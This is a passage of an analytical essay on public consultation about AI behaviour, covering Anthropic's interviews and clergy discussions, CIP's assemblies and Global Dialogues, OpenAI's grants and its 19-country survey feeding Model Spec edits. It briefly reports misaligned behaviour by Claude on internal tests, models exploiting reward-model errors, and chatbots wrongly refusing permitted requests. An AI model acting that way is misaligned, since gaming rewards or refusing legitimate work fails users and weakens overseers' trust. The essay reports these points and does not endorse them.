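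Anthropic says that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but the steps it lists are a follow-up study of Claude's effects on wellbeing, work with scientists and nonprofits, and more research on economic harm. It adds that the answers reinforced the importance of work already under way, which in Vrydagh's terms is continuous influence at most. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page states that the research team turns its findings into "changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations, and product improvements", but gives no example from the interviews. Staff may well make different decisions after reading thousands of personal stories, but outsiders would have no way to check this.

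### Conversations with clergy and scholars

Anthropic has come closer to changing Claude's behaviour through a smaller exercise. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes its discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. They discussed how good character forms and what it would mean for an AI to be good.

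In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about mentors, whom people can turn to when under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar might help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests.

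The announcement gives no figures, and Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. Testing a tool that returned a neutral sentence would help separate the two, since Claude would still pause but would get no moral advice. Even if the reminder accounts for most of the improvement, it reaches Claude during a task and doesn't change the trained model. Anthropic doesn't say that it has put the tool into a released product.

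The discussions were also expert consultation rather than public input. Anthropic sought these people out for their learning and their standing in a tradition, and the scholars offered a theory of how character develops, not a report of what ordinary people want. Believers didn't choose the scholars to speak for them and had no vote on the result, although a religious scholar may know more about what millions of believers care about than chatbot interviews can reveal. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the groups or their countries, so readers can't tell how many came from outside Europe and North America.

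In the announcement, Anthropic says no more about the constitution itself than "we hope these conversations might inform the practical work of developing Claude". Six months later, in late November 2026, the web page for *Claude's Constitution* still opened with the January preface almost word for word, and this opening did not mention the discussions or the interviews. Anthropic may have revised later clauses, since it has promised to keep the online text up to date.

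## Alignment assemblies, OpenAI's ten grants and the Global Dialogues

Anthropic chose the questions for its interviews and analysed the answers itself. Other consultations started outside the teams that train models. Their organisers have more freedom over what to ask, but they depend on a developer to act on the answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) launched its alignment assemblies in February 2023, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five for that year. One gathered policymakers' views on AI and democracy through a White House summit. Another, with Taiwan's digital ministry, asked how the government should respond to generative AI, and CIP expected the results to enter policy within a year. A third helped Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, decide how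 to respond to companies training AI on works under those licences. Only the other two involved an AI developer, and both consulted only Americans. One produced the American AI constitution with Anthropic, and the other was an exercise with OpenAI on the risks of language models.

### Ranking AI's risks with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes a two-week exercise in June 2023 in which 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about what would make AI safe for the public. A website showed each person two possible endings at a time, and they picked the one they preferred. People could also add their own endings, and the site ranked all the endings by how often people chose them.

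CIP wrote 92 of the 136 endings and participants wrote the other 44, but the top five all came from participants. CIP's seed statements therefore influenced the result less than the seed statements did in the vote on Anthropic's constitution. The top ending was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A demand for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" came last.

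CIP had designed the exercise to produce ideas for evaluations, which are tests of a model's behaviour. Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article for OpenAI's online forum, that the ranking would inform the company's evaluations and its criteria for releasing models. But much of what people ranked highly was about oversight and government. Testing a chatbot can show whether it pretends to be human, which was one of CIP's seeds, but not whether a country has enough regulation.

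Overreliance was easier to act on. CIP recommended, for example, measuring how often users believe a false claim from a chatbot compared with the same claim from a person. Six participants discussed overreliance with OpenAI at a roundtable. One compared ChatGPT to GPS, which had stopped people memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending the roundtable and then considering and responding to the report. In its reply, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and said it had already discussed the risk in its documentation for GPT-4, which came out three months before the vote. It named no new test or change to a model. OpenAI kept its promise, but the promise was weaker than CIP's claim, when recruiting participants, that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs.

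### Ten grants for democratic methods

OpenAI's nonprofit arm also offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and the ten winning teams had members from 12 countries. OpenAI expected each winning team to involve at least 500 people and to publish a report by October 2023.

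The suggested questions were close to what a developer has to settle in training, such as when, if ever, an assistant should offer emotional support, and whether answers about women's rights should depend on where the user lives. OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour because it could then run A/B tests, comparing a model that followed the public's recommendations with one that didn't. Such tests would have provided evidence that is usually missing on this subject. But the company also wrote that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding", and that the answers mattered less than progress in the methods, so a team could do everything OpenAI asked without any effect on ChatGPT.

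The project with the most direct route to training was Democratic Fine-Tuning. Its chatbot talked people through a scenario and then wrote a "value card" describing what seemed to matter to them. Participants could review and evaluate their own card, whereas the people who voted on Anthropic's constitution had no say in how staff rephrased their statements. Using scenarios also avoids one weakness of voting on slogans, since two people who both want a chatbot to be "respectful" may want different things from it in a particular scenario. The team wanted to combine the cards into a "moral graph", a network of values that a developer could use to fine-tune a model. Someone would still have to turn the graph into example answers or a way of scoring replies, and that step needs a developer or a lot of computing.

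Collective Dialogues, led by Andrew Konya, Lisa Schirch and Colin Irwin, produced policies in ordinary prose. AI drafted clauses from what participants had said, experts selected among them, and the public could vote on the result. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that every guideline from the American sessions, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each session a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced rules that they strongly disliked. Checking support by party does little to protect a minority like this, whose members may be spread across all parties.

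Three other projects reached beyond the usual American samples:

| Project | Where it worked | Method | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rappler | Philippines | Linked online and in-person focus groups | Evidence that speech recognition handled local languages poorly |
| Recursive Public | Taiwan and Britain | An adapted version of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese method of public consultation | A process for finding proposals that opposing groups both support |
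| Ubuntu-AI | Africa | A platform that pays artists and designers for data about their work | A possible source of training data |

Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, but speech-recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribed them poorly. If an organiser relies on such transcripts to summarise a meeting, English speakers' views will be the best recorded, and other participants' views can be lost.

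The Recursive Public team, from vTaiwan and the London think tank Chatham House, held roundtables with different kinds of stakeholders. Participants were interested in using AI to improve democratic processes but wary of giving too much power to AI systems and their developers. Ubuntu-AI let African creatives supply data about their own designs and backgrounds for payment, but hardly asked for their opinions. The data could change what a model knows about African art, which would be a valuable change, but a developer wouldn't learn from it how the contributors want a chatbot to behave.

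OpenAI drew two lessons from the ten projects that apply to any similar exercise. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behave. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. If a developer trains on a single vote, a model that people will use for a year or more may reflect opinions that voters held only briefly.

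### The Collective Alignment team

In January 2024, OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior". The team would also run pilots that used the grant teams' prototypes to steer models. This was a much firmer commitment than the grants, because it made a team inside the company that trains the models responsible for public input. According to OpenAI Forum's *Collective Alignment*, the team existed by April, and one of its members, product manager Teddy Lee, was presenting its work.

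It is less clear what happened to the prototypes. OpenAI published the teams' code and linked to their reports in a public repository, which OpenAI (2023) described as a place for the teams to share their work. As of January 2025, nobody had added to it since March 2024. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't train a model on the work, because a company would do any training on its own systems and wouldn't need to update a public repository. But the January 2024 announcement, which discusses the projects' lessons at length, also doesn't name any model that OpenAI had trained on their results.

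OpenAI used the phrase "collective alignment" again in 2025 for a survey in 19 countries, which it ran itself and compared with its Model Spec.

### Who takes part in the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) moved from single consultations to a repeated one. After a pilot, it launched the Global Dialogues at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for large group discussions. They answer set questions and write replies in their own words for others to agree or disagree with. CIP uses AI to help with translation, but its description of the method doesn't list the languages offered.

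Hadfield and Konya (2026) examined the first seven rounds in *The Global Representativeness Index*. Hadfield works at CIP and Konya led Collective Dialogues, so the paper is close to a self-assessment, though an unusually critical one.

| Round | People | Countries | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | about 60 | 199 |
| 2 | 1,105 | about 55 | 136 |
| 3 | 971 | 63 | 166 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 57 | 233 |
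| 5 | 1,057 | about 60 | 195 |
| 6 | 1,037 | about 60 | 202 |
| 7 | 1,022 | 65 | 188 |

The last column needs some explanation. Hadfield and Konya divide the world into groups, such as women aged 26 to 35 in Kenya, and compare each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q. Their index is

1 − ½ × (the sum of |p − q| over all groups)

so a perfect match scores 1. Imagine a world of two countries, with 80% of the people in one and 20% in the other, and a sample of 100 split evenly between them. The index is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7, which means that 30 of the 100 people would have to come from the other country instead.

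Researchers can correct for this by weighting each person from the larger country by 1.6 and each person from the smaller one by 0.4. But the average then depends heavily on fewer people, which makes it less precise. The loss is the sum of q²/p, where q is a country's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. Here that is 0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.5 = 1.36. The 100 people therefore give an average only as precise as about 74 people would in a sample with the right proportions, a number called the effective sample size.

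For the Global Dialogues, the index is almost perfect for gender alone (0.99) and good for continents (0.83). It falls to 0.60 for countries and to 0.34 for country, gender and age together, where even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79. The effective sample averages 189, which also excludes respondents whom Hadfield and Konya couldn't match to a group in the population data. A result of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points in a random sample of 189, compared with 3 points in a sample of 1,075, the average size of a round. When Hadfield and Konya weight by country and by urban or rural residence instead, the effective sample drops to about 96, because online surveys reach few rural people.

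The rounds are still useful. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey that samples people at random within each country, has an effective sample of about 5,700 but scores lower on the index (0.20) because it covers fewer countries. The Global Dialogues are a reasonable guide to large differences of opinion across the world's internet users, but a poor guide to any one country, since each round has about 18 people per country on average. Weighting also can't correct for the kind of person who signs up to Prolific. A farmer in rural Uganda who has never used a chatbot is probably missing altogether, and counting a student in Kampala several times won't add the farmer's opinion.

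The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has been less careful in its publicity. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) claims more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues that year, but the seven rounds above total 7,522. CIP has continued the series with rounds of about the same size. In 2026, it published results from 1,041 people in 64 countries on sharing the wealth that AI creates, and from 1,103 people in 69 countries on AI and democracy.

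### What people said

The best-known result, from the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *How the World Lives with AI*, is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. CIP's review of 2025 mistakenly gives 58% as the figure for this second statement. About 55% trusted chatbots, while about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

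Other answers are much closer to instructions for a model. In the sixth round, on AI agents that can book trips or move money, about eight in ten people preferred an agent that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes situations, even if this makes it slower. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people also wanted agents to explain their reasons and make actions easy to undo. Asked about children, 81% said AI was a valuable educational tool, but 87% worried about emotional dependency and 73% supported actively discouraging attachment.

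A developer could easily turn these answers into training rules such as "ask before spending the user's money", and could measure the effect against a comparison model. At least on permission, the margins are also large enough that the result would hold even if the sample were weak. The Global Dialogues' answers are more usable for training than the hopes and fears Anthropic collected in a larger exercise, which were mostly too broad to turn into rules. But no company has agreed in advance to train a model on the Global Dialogues.

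### From answers to tests

CIP has mainly put the results to technical use by building tests from them. Agnew, its research director, describes one for "digital twins", which are models that stand in for real people in surveys or decisions. The test compares a model's prediction of how a particular group would answer a Global Dialogues question with that group's real answers. A company that wants to survey simulated Brazilian parents instead of real ones, for example, should know how accurate the simulation is.

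This measures how well a model predicts people's opinions, not whether it acts on them. A chatbot might correctly predict that most parents want it to discourage attachment and still tell a lonely 12-year-old that it will always be there. The real answers are also unreliable for small groups, where such tests would be most interesting. If a round has 18 people from a country, about nine of them are women, and one woman changing her mind moves the "correct" answer for that group by about 11 points.

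CIP's platform Weval tests behaviour more directly. For one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what political bias in a chatbot would look like, which led to 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the replies. In October 2026, CIP described a similar evaluation of free expression, built with 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. Public input from several countries could change a model through an evaluation like this, if the developer cares about its score.

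The largest set of tests, Samiksha, comes from India alone. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs it with Microsoft Research and the data company Karya, and it has more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgements. Indian civil society groups suggested the topics, and Karya's workers wrote queries and chose between models' replies. Experts then checked a sample of the choices. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who writes, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want him jailed. A chatbot answers in English with a section of the Domestic Violence Act. A reply informed by a helpline counsellor would ask, in her mix of languages, whether she wants to talk to someone first, and give her the number of a confidential 24-hour line.

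Karya's workers judged replies by criteria that others had set, such as clarity and accuracy, so they were closer to hired raters than to a consulted public. But they and the civil society groups brought knowledge that a rater in California would not have. The workers' choices between replies also have the same form as preference data, so a developer could use them to train a model as well as to test one. It would have to keep some of them out of training, because a model tested on data it was trained on will look better than it is.

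### What developers have said about using the results

CIP lists Meta, the Canadian developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used the Global Dialogues to question their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also writes that in 2025 its evaluations "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning." If that is right, some model behaves differently because of CIP's work. But CIP names neither the model nor the change, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new training run to a remark in a meeting.

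The companies have paid attention. The sixth round fed into a forum on AI agents that Stanford University organised with Meta, Cohere and others. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, more than 500 people from 30 countries used the open data to make games, research papers and benchmarks, and the OpenAI Forum hosted the awards, with an OpenAI researcher moderating. However, hosting a prize takes little effort and doesn't commit a company to anything.

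Anthropic (2026) was more specific about the work in India. When it opened its Bengaluru office in February, it announced that it was building evaluations with CIP and Karya on subjects such as farming and law, with help from Indian nonprofits. It said this work "will inform how we improve future models" for speakers of Indian languages. Anthropic was describing a plan to train on lessons from the tests and did not say it had done so. The plan has no connection with the Global Dialogues. Anthropic also reported that its models had improved after it gathered better training data in ten Indian languages, but the company had selected that data itself.

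### Assemblies that address governments

Some organisers have stopped waiting for developers to act and have turned to governments. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. In July 2026 it launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting unrelated to CIP's Global Dialogues surveys. In September it ran workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use to hold its own assembly.

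A campaign like this could reach people whom Prolific can't, since a village meeting doesn't require an account or a fast connection. But it would take much longer to influence a model. Diplomats would have to accept an assembly's conclusions, which would then have to become a rule or standard that binds a company, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore and her co-author, Audrey Tang, both know the company-led experiments well. OpenAI thanked Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, in both of its grant announcements, and Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, is a research fellow at CIP.

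In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down, and Landemore and Tang ask why it doesn't. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, and will race if it doesn't. The rivals therefore need assurance, which Landemore and Tang think requires both inspection and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors can't give a rival government that assurance if the companies engage them and choose the limits they check against.

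The argument depends on those numbers. If racing against a rival who has slowed down were worth 5, each side would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, and a trusted witness would only confirm that the other side was easy to beat. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown if gaining that lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is persuasive for a government that believes the danger is real, but some governments may not believe it. Even a global assembly that slowed the race could do so without discussing how a chatbot should answer someone with chest pain.

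## OpenAI's survey in 19 countries and the change to its Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, compared their preferences with its Model Spec and then edited the document. OpenAI ran the survey itself, so it didn't have to persuade another company to act on the answers. This is the closest known case of public input from several countries changing the rules a leading developer sets for its models. The best-documented edit reworded one rule on political content, but the old rule already allowed almost everything the new one does.

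### The pilots and the survey

The work goes back at least to February 2025, when OpenAI announced a major revision of the document in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI also mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people each reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It was using the pilots to work out how to consider much broader public input in future.

OpenAI published the survey on 27 August 2025. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants were originally from more than 50 countries. They all had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

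The English requirement probably narrowed the range of opinion, since people in Chile or Japan who read English comfortably are likely to have had more schooling than most people there. A third of the sample was in the United States, which left an average of only about 37 people in each of the other 18 countries. OpenAI's demographic appendix seems to group nine of those countries together, including Argentina, Canada and Malaysia, presumably because each had so few participants.

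OpenAI showed participants prompts chosen because people could reasonably disagree about the best answer, rather than asking them to read the whole Model Spec. In one published sample, the user asks for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini and adds "explicit language OK". Each prompt came with four possible answers, one written by GPT-4o and three that the researchers generated to cover a realistic range of opinions on how a chatbot should reply. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote criteria of their own. Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts, so there were between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings in all.

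These rankings have the same form as preference data and, like the scenarios in Democratic Fine-Tuning, they avoid the vagueness of slogans. However, participants in the August survey could only react to subjects OpenAI had picked. Unlike people in the pilots, they did not see proposed rules, so OpenAI had to infer the rules from their rankings.

### What 80% agreement means

To compare participants' rankings of four answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before answering) that read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers according to it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average.

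Suppose a user asks for a speech supporting a candidate, and the four answers are these:

- A refuses.
- B gives arguments for and against the candidate.
- C is a speech for the general public.
- D is a speech that plays on the fears of young mothers.

The ranker puts the four answers in the order C, B, A, D, and a participant prefers C, B, D, A. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%, and differ only on A and D. But that pair determines whether the chatbot should target a group of voters or refuse to, so a figure of 80% can easily hide a serious disagreement. OpenAI probably counted agreement by pairs, and if so, a ranker that ordered the answers at random would score 50% on average.

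OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Part of the 80% agreement may therefore come from that training. Running the ranker again without the Model Spec would help to show how much. If agreement fell only to 78%, the Model Spec would account for little of it. OpenAI also points out that many of the Model Spec's rules are open to interpretation, such as the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Another model might interpret that rule differently and produce a different figure.

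It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other. A ranker that matches people 80% of the time is doing about as well as could be expected if two people picked at random put 75% of pairs in the same order, but poorly if they agree on 95%.

The breakdown by subject is more useful than the average. GPT-5 Thinking rated each conversation's relevance to each section of the Model Spec from 1 to 5, and OpenAI calculated agreement for a section using only the conversations rated 5. People agreed strongly with the rules on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the ranker simply tended to pick popular answers, that wouldn't easily explain why it did worse on these subjects, so the gaps probably reflect real differences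 between the public's views and the Model Spec.

The average could also hide differences between countries. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left "cultural divides", where no single default will satisfy everyone, to later research. It suggested that it might one day write several sets of defaults for different value systems.

OpenAI released the responses as a public dataset, collective-alignment-1, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Comparisons between countries need care because 37 people from one country is a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and they may not all have seen the same prompt. Comparisons that combine many prompts, or several similar countries, would be safer than a claim about what Kenyans think of one answer.

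### From disagreements to proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into edits, one mostly automated and the other led by a researcher.

In the automated method, a reasoning model used the rankings and the participants' reasons to propose a change to the Model Spec. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the answers again using the edited document, and OpenAI selected the edits that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. The researchers gave the reasoning model conversations in large batches to find broad patterns, and also one at a time to find subtler issues. The proposals from the two approaches overlapped substantially.

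An edit could pass this test without expressing what people meant. A model searching for better wording could find a phrase that happens to push the ranker towards the popular answer, just as a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. OpenAI accepts that the results depend on how the ranker interprets the document and could change with a different model.

In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported the intention behind each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. This method picked up things the automated one missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to pay attention to indirect signs that someone was suicidal. But a researcher can read only a limited amount, so OpenAI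 doesn't expect the method to work with many more participants.

Both methods inferred a rule for millions of conversations from comments about single answers. Someone who writes "I liked this one because it just wrote the speech" may not want the same treatment for every candidate in every election. OpenAI calls this kind of inference "not an exact science" and says the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed change and its effects. It didn't do this with the final proposals. Showing participants the old and new wording would have been a small addition to the survey. The public could vote on finished policies in Collective Dialogues, one of the projects OpenAI had funded in 2023.

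OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits, risks that the survey couldn't reveal and changes the company was already making. The research team rewrote the proposals by hand throughout the process, so the final wording is OpenAI's even where the idea came from participants. Where a proposal matched a change already under way, the survey may have made no difference.

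OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal was a clarification if participants wanted something that the Model Spec already supported but had worded ambiguously, and a change of principle if they wanted something that conflicted with the Spec. OpenAI added that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority, especially those at the top level, which it then called Platform. The rule on political content was at that level.

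### The old rule and the new one

The rule forbids the chatbot from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. OpenAI changed the second paragraph, which covers the political content that is still allowed. The table compares the two versions of that paragraph, from the April 2025 and October 2025 Model Specs.

| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
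| What is allowed | "general persuasive political content" | political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" |
| Politicians, parties and campaigns | Allowed, including content that "supports or criticizes" a specific one | Allowed "regardless of the political topic or the subject" |
| Condition | It must not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them | The same |
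| A persuasive speech for "Candidate X" | Allowed | Allowed |

The new version is clearer. "General" in the old rule could describe either the audience or the subject, whereas the new rule specifies the audience. It also explicitly covers every political topic, so an essay in favour of a new water tax clearly qualifies. But the old rule didn't forbid such an essay, and it already permitted content for or against a named politician. Both versions give the same four examples and judge them the same way. The change is small and counts as a clarification under OpenAI's own definition.

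The change can look bigger in secondary accounts. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the survey, quotes the old rule without the words about specific politicians, parties and campaigns. A reader comparing the old and new rules there could conclude that the public had persuaded OpenAI to allow campaign speeches, but OpenAI had allowed them since at least April.

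The evidence that the survey led to the change is fairly good, because there is an earlier version to compare with and a statement from OpenAI about why it made changes. In the 12 September 2025 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits "several other improvements" to public input from the collective alignment process. The reworded rule was in the Model Spec by 27 October, and OpenAI did not mention politics in its summary of the October update, so the new wording most likely arrived in September. In Vrydagh's scheme for judging citizens' panels, the rewording would count as a small improvement to an existing plan.

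The rule is probably still in effect. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to it, though the August update also included unspecified "small changes and copy edits".

By October 2025 the Model Spec also included an example, absent from the April version, in which a user asks for a short paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and transgender people is outdated and harmful. The chatbot should write it, and a refusal counts as a violation. The survey may well have prompted the addition, since criticism of pseudoscience was one of the subjects on which participants and the ranker disagreed, but the release notes don't list which edits came from the public. This example could affect a cautious model more than the political rewording could, because it labels a specific refusal as wrong.

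The October version also changed what a good refusal looks like. In April, the example answer to a request for a letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities was a one-line apology. In October, the chatbot still declines but offers to draft a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Users would notice this change more readily than the reworded rule. OpenAI attributes it to separate work on a new style of refusal called safe completion, not to the survey.

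### What participants wanted and didn't get

Many participants also favoured letting the chatbot write political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI declined to adopt either change.

OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise OpenAI's reason for restricting tailored political content as the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale. In an example from the Model Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot may give him general arguments for the other candidate and information on subjects he cares about, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him, because anyone could then get a script for manipulating a 41-year-old father by pretending to be one.

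A participant who read only the father's request could reasonably prefer the tailored answer, because that one answer helps him. The danger comes from someone making the same request 100,000 times with different voters in mind. OpenAI acknowledges that its study asked about individual prompts and didn't necessarily lead people to consider these wider effects. It concluded that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice.

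This is a good reason to hesitate, but OpenAI could have told participants about the risk and asked them to rank the answers again. If most had still wanted tailored content, keeping its rule would have meant overruling an informed public. If most had changed their minds, the rule would have gained support. The change that OpenAI did adopt has the same weakness, since participants had no more reason to think about the wider effects of speeches for a broad audience. In practice, OpenAI asked for stronger evidence when the public disagreed with its policy than when the public agreed.

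OpenAI has since made the ban on targeting harder to lift. In September 2025 it renamed its top level of authority Root and placed it above System, whose rules OpenAI can vary through standing instructions to the chatbot. The ban is now a Root rule, so those instructions can't override it. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, a help page for users, also prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks them before they go out. These restrictions apply to everyone, not only to official campaigns. The reworded rule allows the chatbot to write a speech for Candidate X, but a campaign that uses it to produce or adapt messages at scale breaks OpenAI's policies.

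Erotica is a different case because OpenAI already wanted to allow it in some form. The April 2025 Model Spec says that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, and that OpenAI was exploring how to offer one in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI in effect told participants' supporters that it agreed but needed more research and product work to do it safely. It also noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

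The October 2025 Model Spec still prohibited erotica outside scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. If a user asks for a sexual story about two people on a train, the chatbot should offer a non-explicit version. However, the rule became a System rule rather than a Root rule, so OpenAI can relax it for some users, such as verified adults, through standing instructions, without rewriting the Model Spec. OpenAI had placed both rules at the same level in April. Within six months, the public's request about erotica had become easier to grant and its other request harder.

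OpenAI's later updates to the Model Spec dealt mainly with teenagers rather than adults. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include refusing sexualised roleplay, and in August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. In its summaries of those updates, OpenAI announced no permission for adult erotica. If OpenAI does permit it, the survey will deserve only a little of the credit, because the company had been considering the change for more than a year before it published the survey results.

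### Whether OpenAI trained a model on the change

OpenAI wrote in the same October document that it trains its models to follow the principles in the Model Spec. Models it has trained since then may therefore have learned from the reworded rule. But OpenAI's account of the survey reports changes to the Model Spec and doesn't describe any training.

The way OpenAI writes the Model Spec makes it harder to assume that a change to the text also changed how models were trained. In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation", in which staff put existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into simpler and more consistent language. Training on a rule written this way may already be under way when the text appears. When a change starts with public input, OpenAI edits the document first, and someone then has to make sure that the new wording reaches the detailed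 policies, the training examples or the models that grade answers during training.

Even then, the model may not behave as the Model Spec says. OpenAI lists several reasons besides the delay between an update and the next round of training. Training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the document, which the company treats as a serious bug. Training also can't cover every situation that users will create. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then respond wrongly to unfamiliar requests. For example, a chatbot that had learned to write speeches for "Candidate X" might still refuse when a user named a real and unpopular politician.

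OpenAI sometimes says whose views went into a model. In its release notes, it credits mental health experts with guiding an October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant and describes a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant as a direct response to user feedback. Since the survey, it has mentioned collective alignment in the notes only once, in the September 2025 entry about the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI may have trained on the survey's results without saying so, but the public record supports only the claim that it changed the Model Spec.

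The rewording may also have required little new training. If OpenAI's models were already writing political speeches for broad audiences, as the April rule allowed, a new model that followed the reworded rule perfectly would give the same answers.

### What the compliance tests can detect

OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec don't measure the changed rule separately. Guo and Wolfe report results for the whole document and for each of its main sections. Their 596 prompts average two or three per clause. If a model went from failing all three prompts on one clause to passing them all, its overall score would rise by half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe call their tests a "low-resolution view" and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

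The overall scores didn't jump after the survey either. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI used as the ranker before it published the new wording, complied on 89% of prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, complied on 87%. Among the faster Instant models, the score rose from 82% for GPT-5 to 84% for GPT-5.3. These changes are small and go in opposite directions, so they can't show whether one sentence on politics had an effect.

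The grading, like the survey's ranking of answers, relies on GPT-5 Thinking. The model reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the prompt's note on compliance, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores and count only a 6 or 7 as compliant. They checked the notes against sample replies that people had labelled, which should catch many errors. But GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, and they got the highest score. If it misinterprets a rule, its replies and its grades may contain the same mistake.

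*SpecEval*, the outside audit, also doesn't settle whether the survey changed what a model was trained to do. Its 79% compliance figure for GPT-4.1 is an average across the Model Spec, and OpenAI released that model in April 2025, four months before publishing the survey. At most, the figure is a rough baseline for how closely an earlier model followed the rules.

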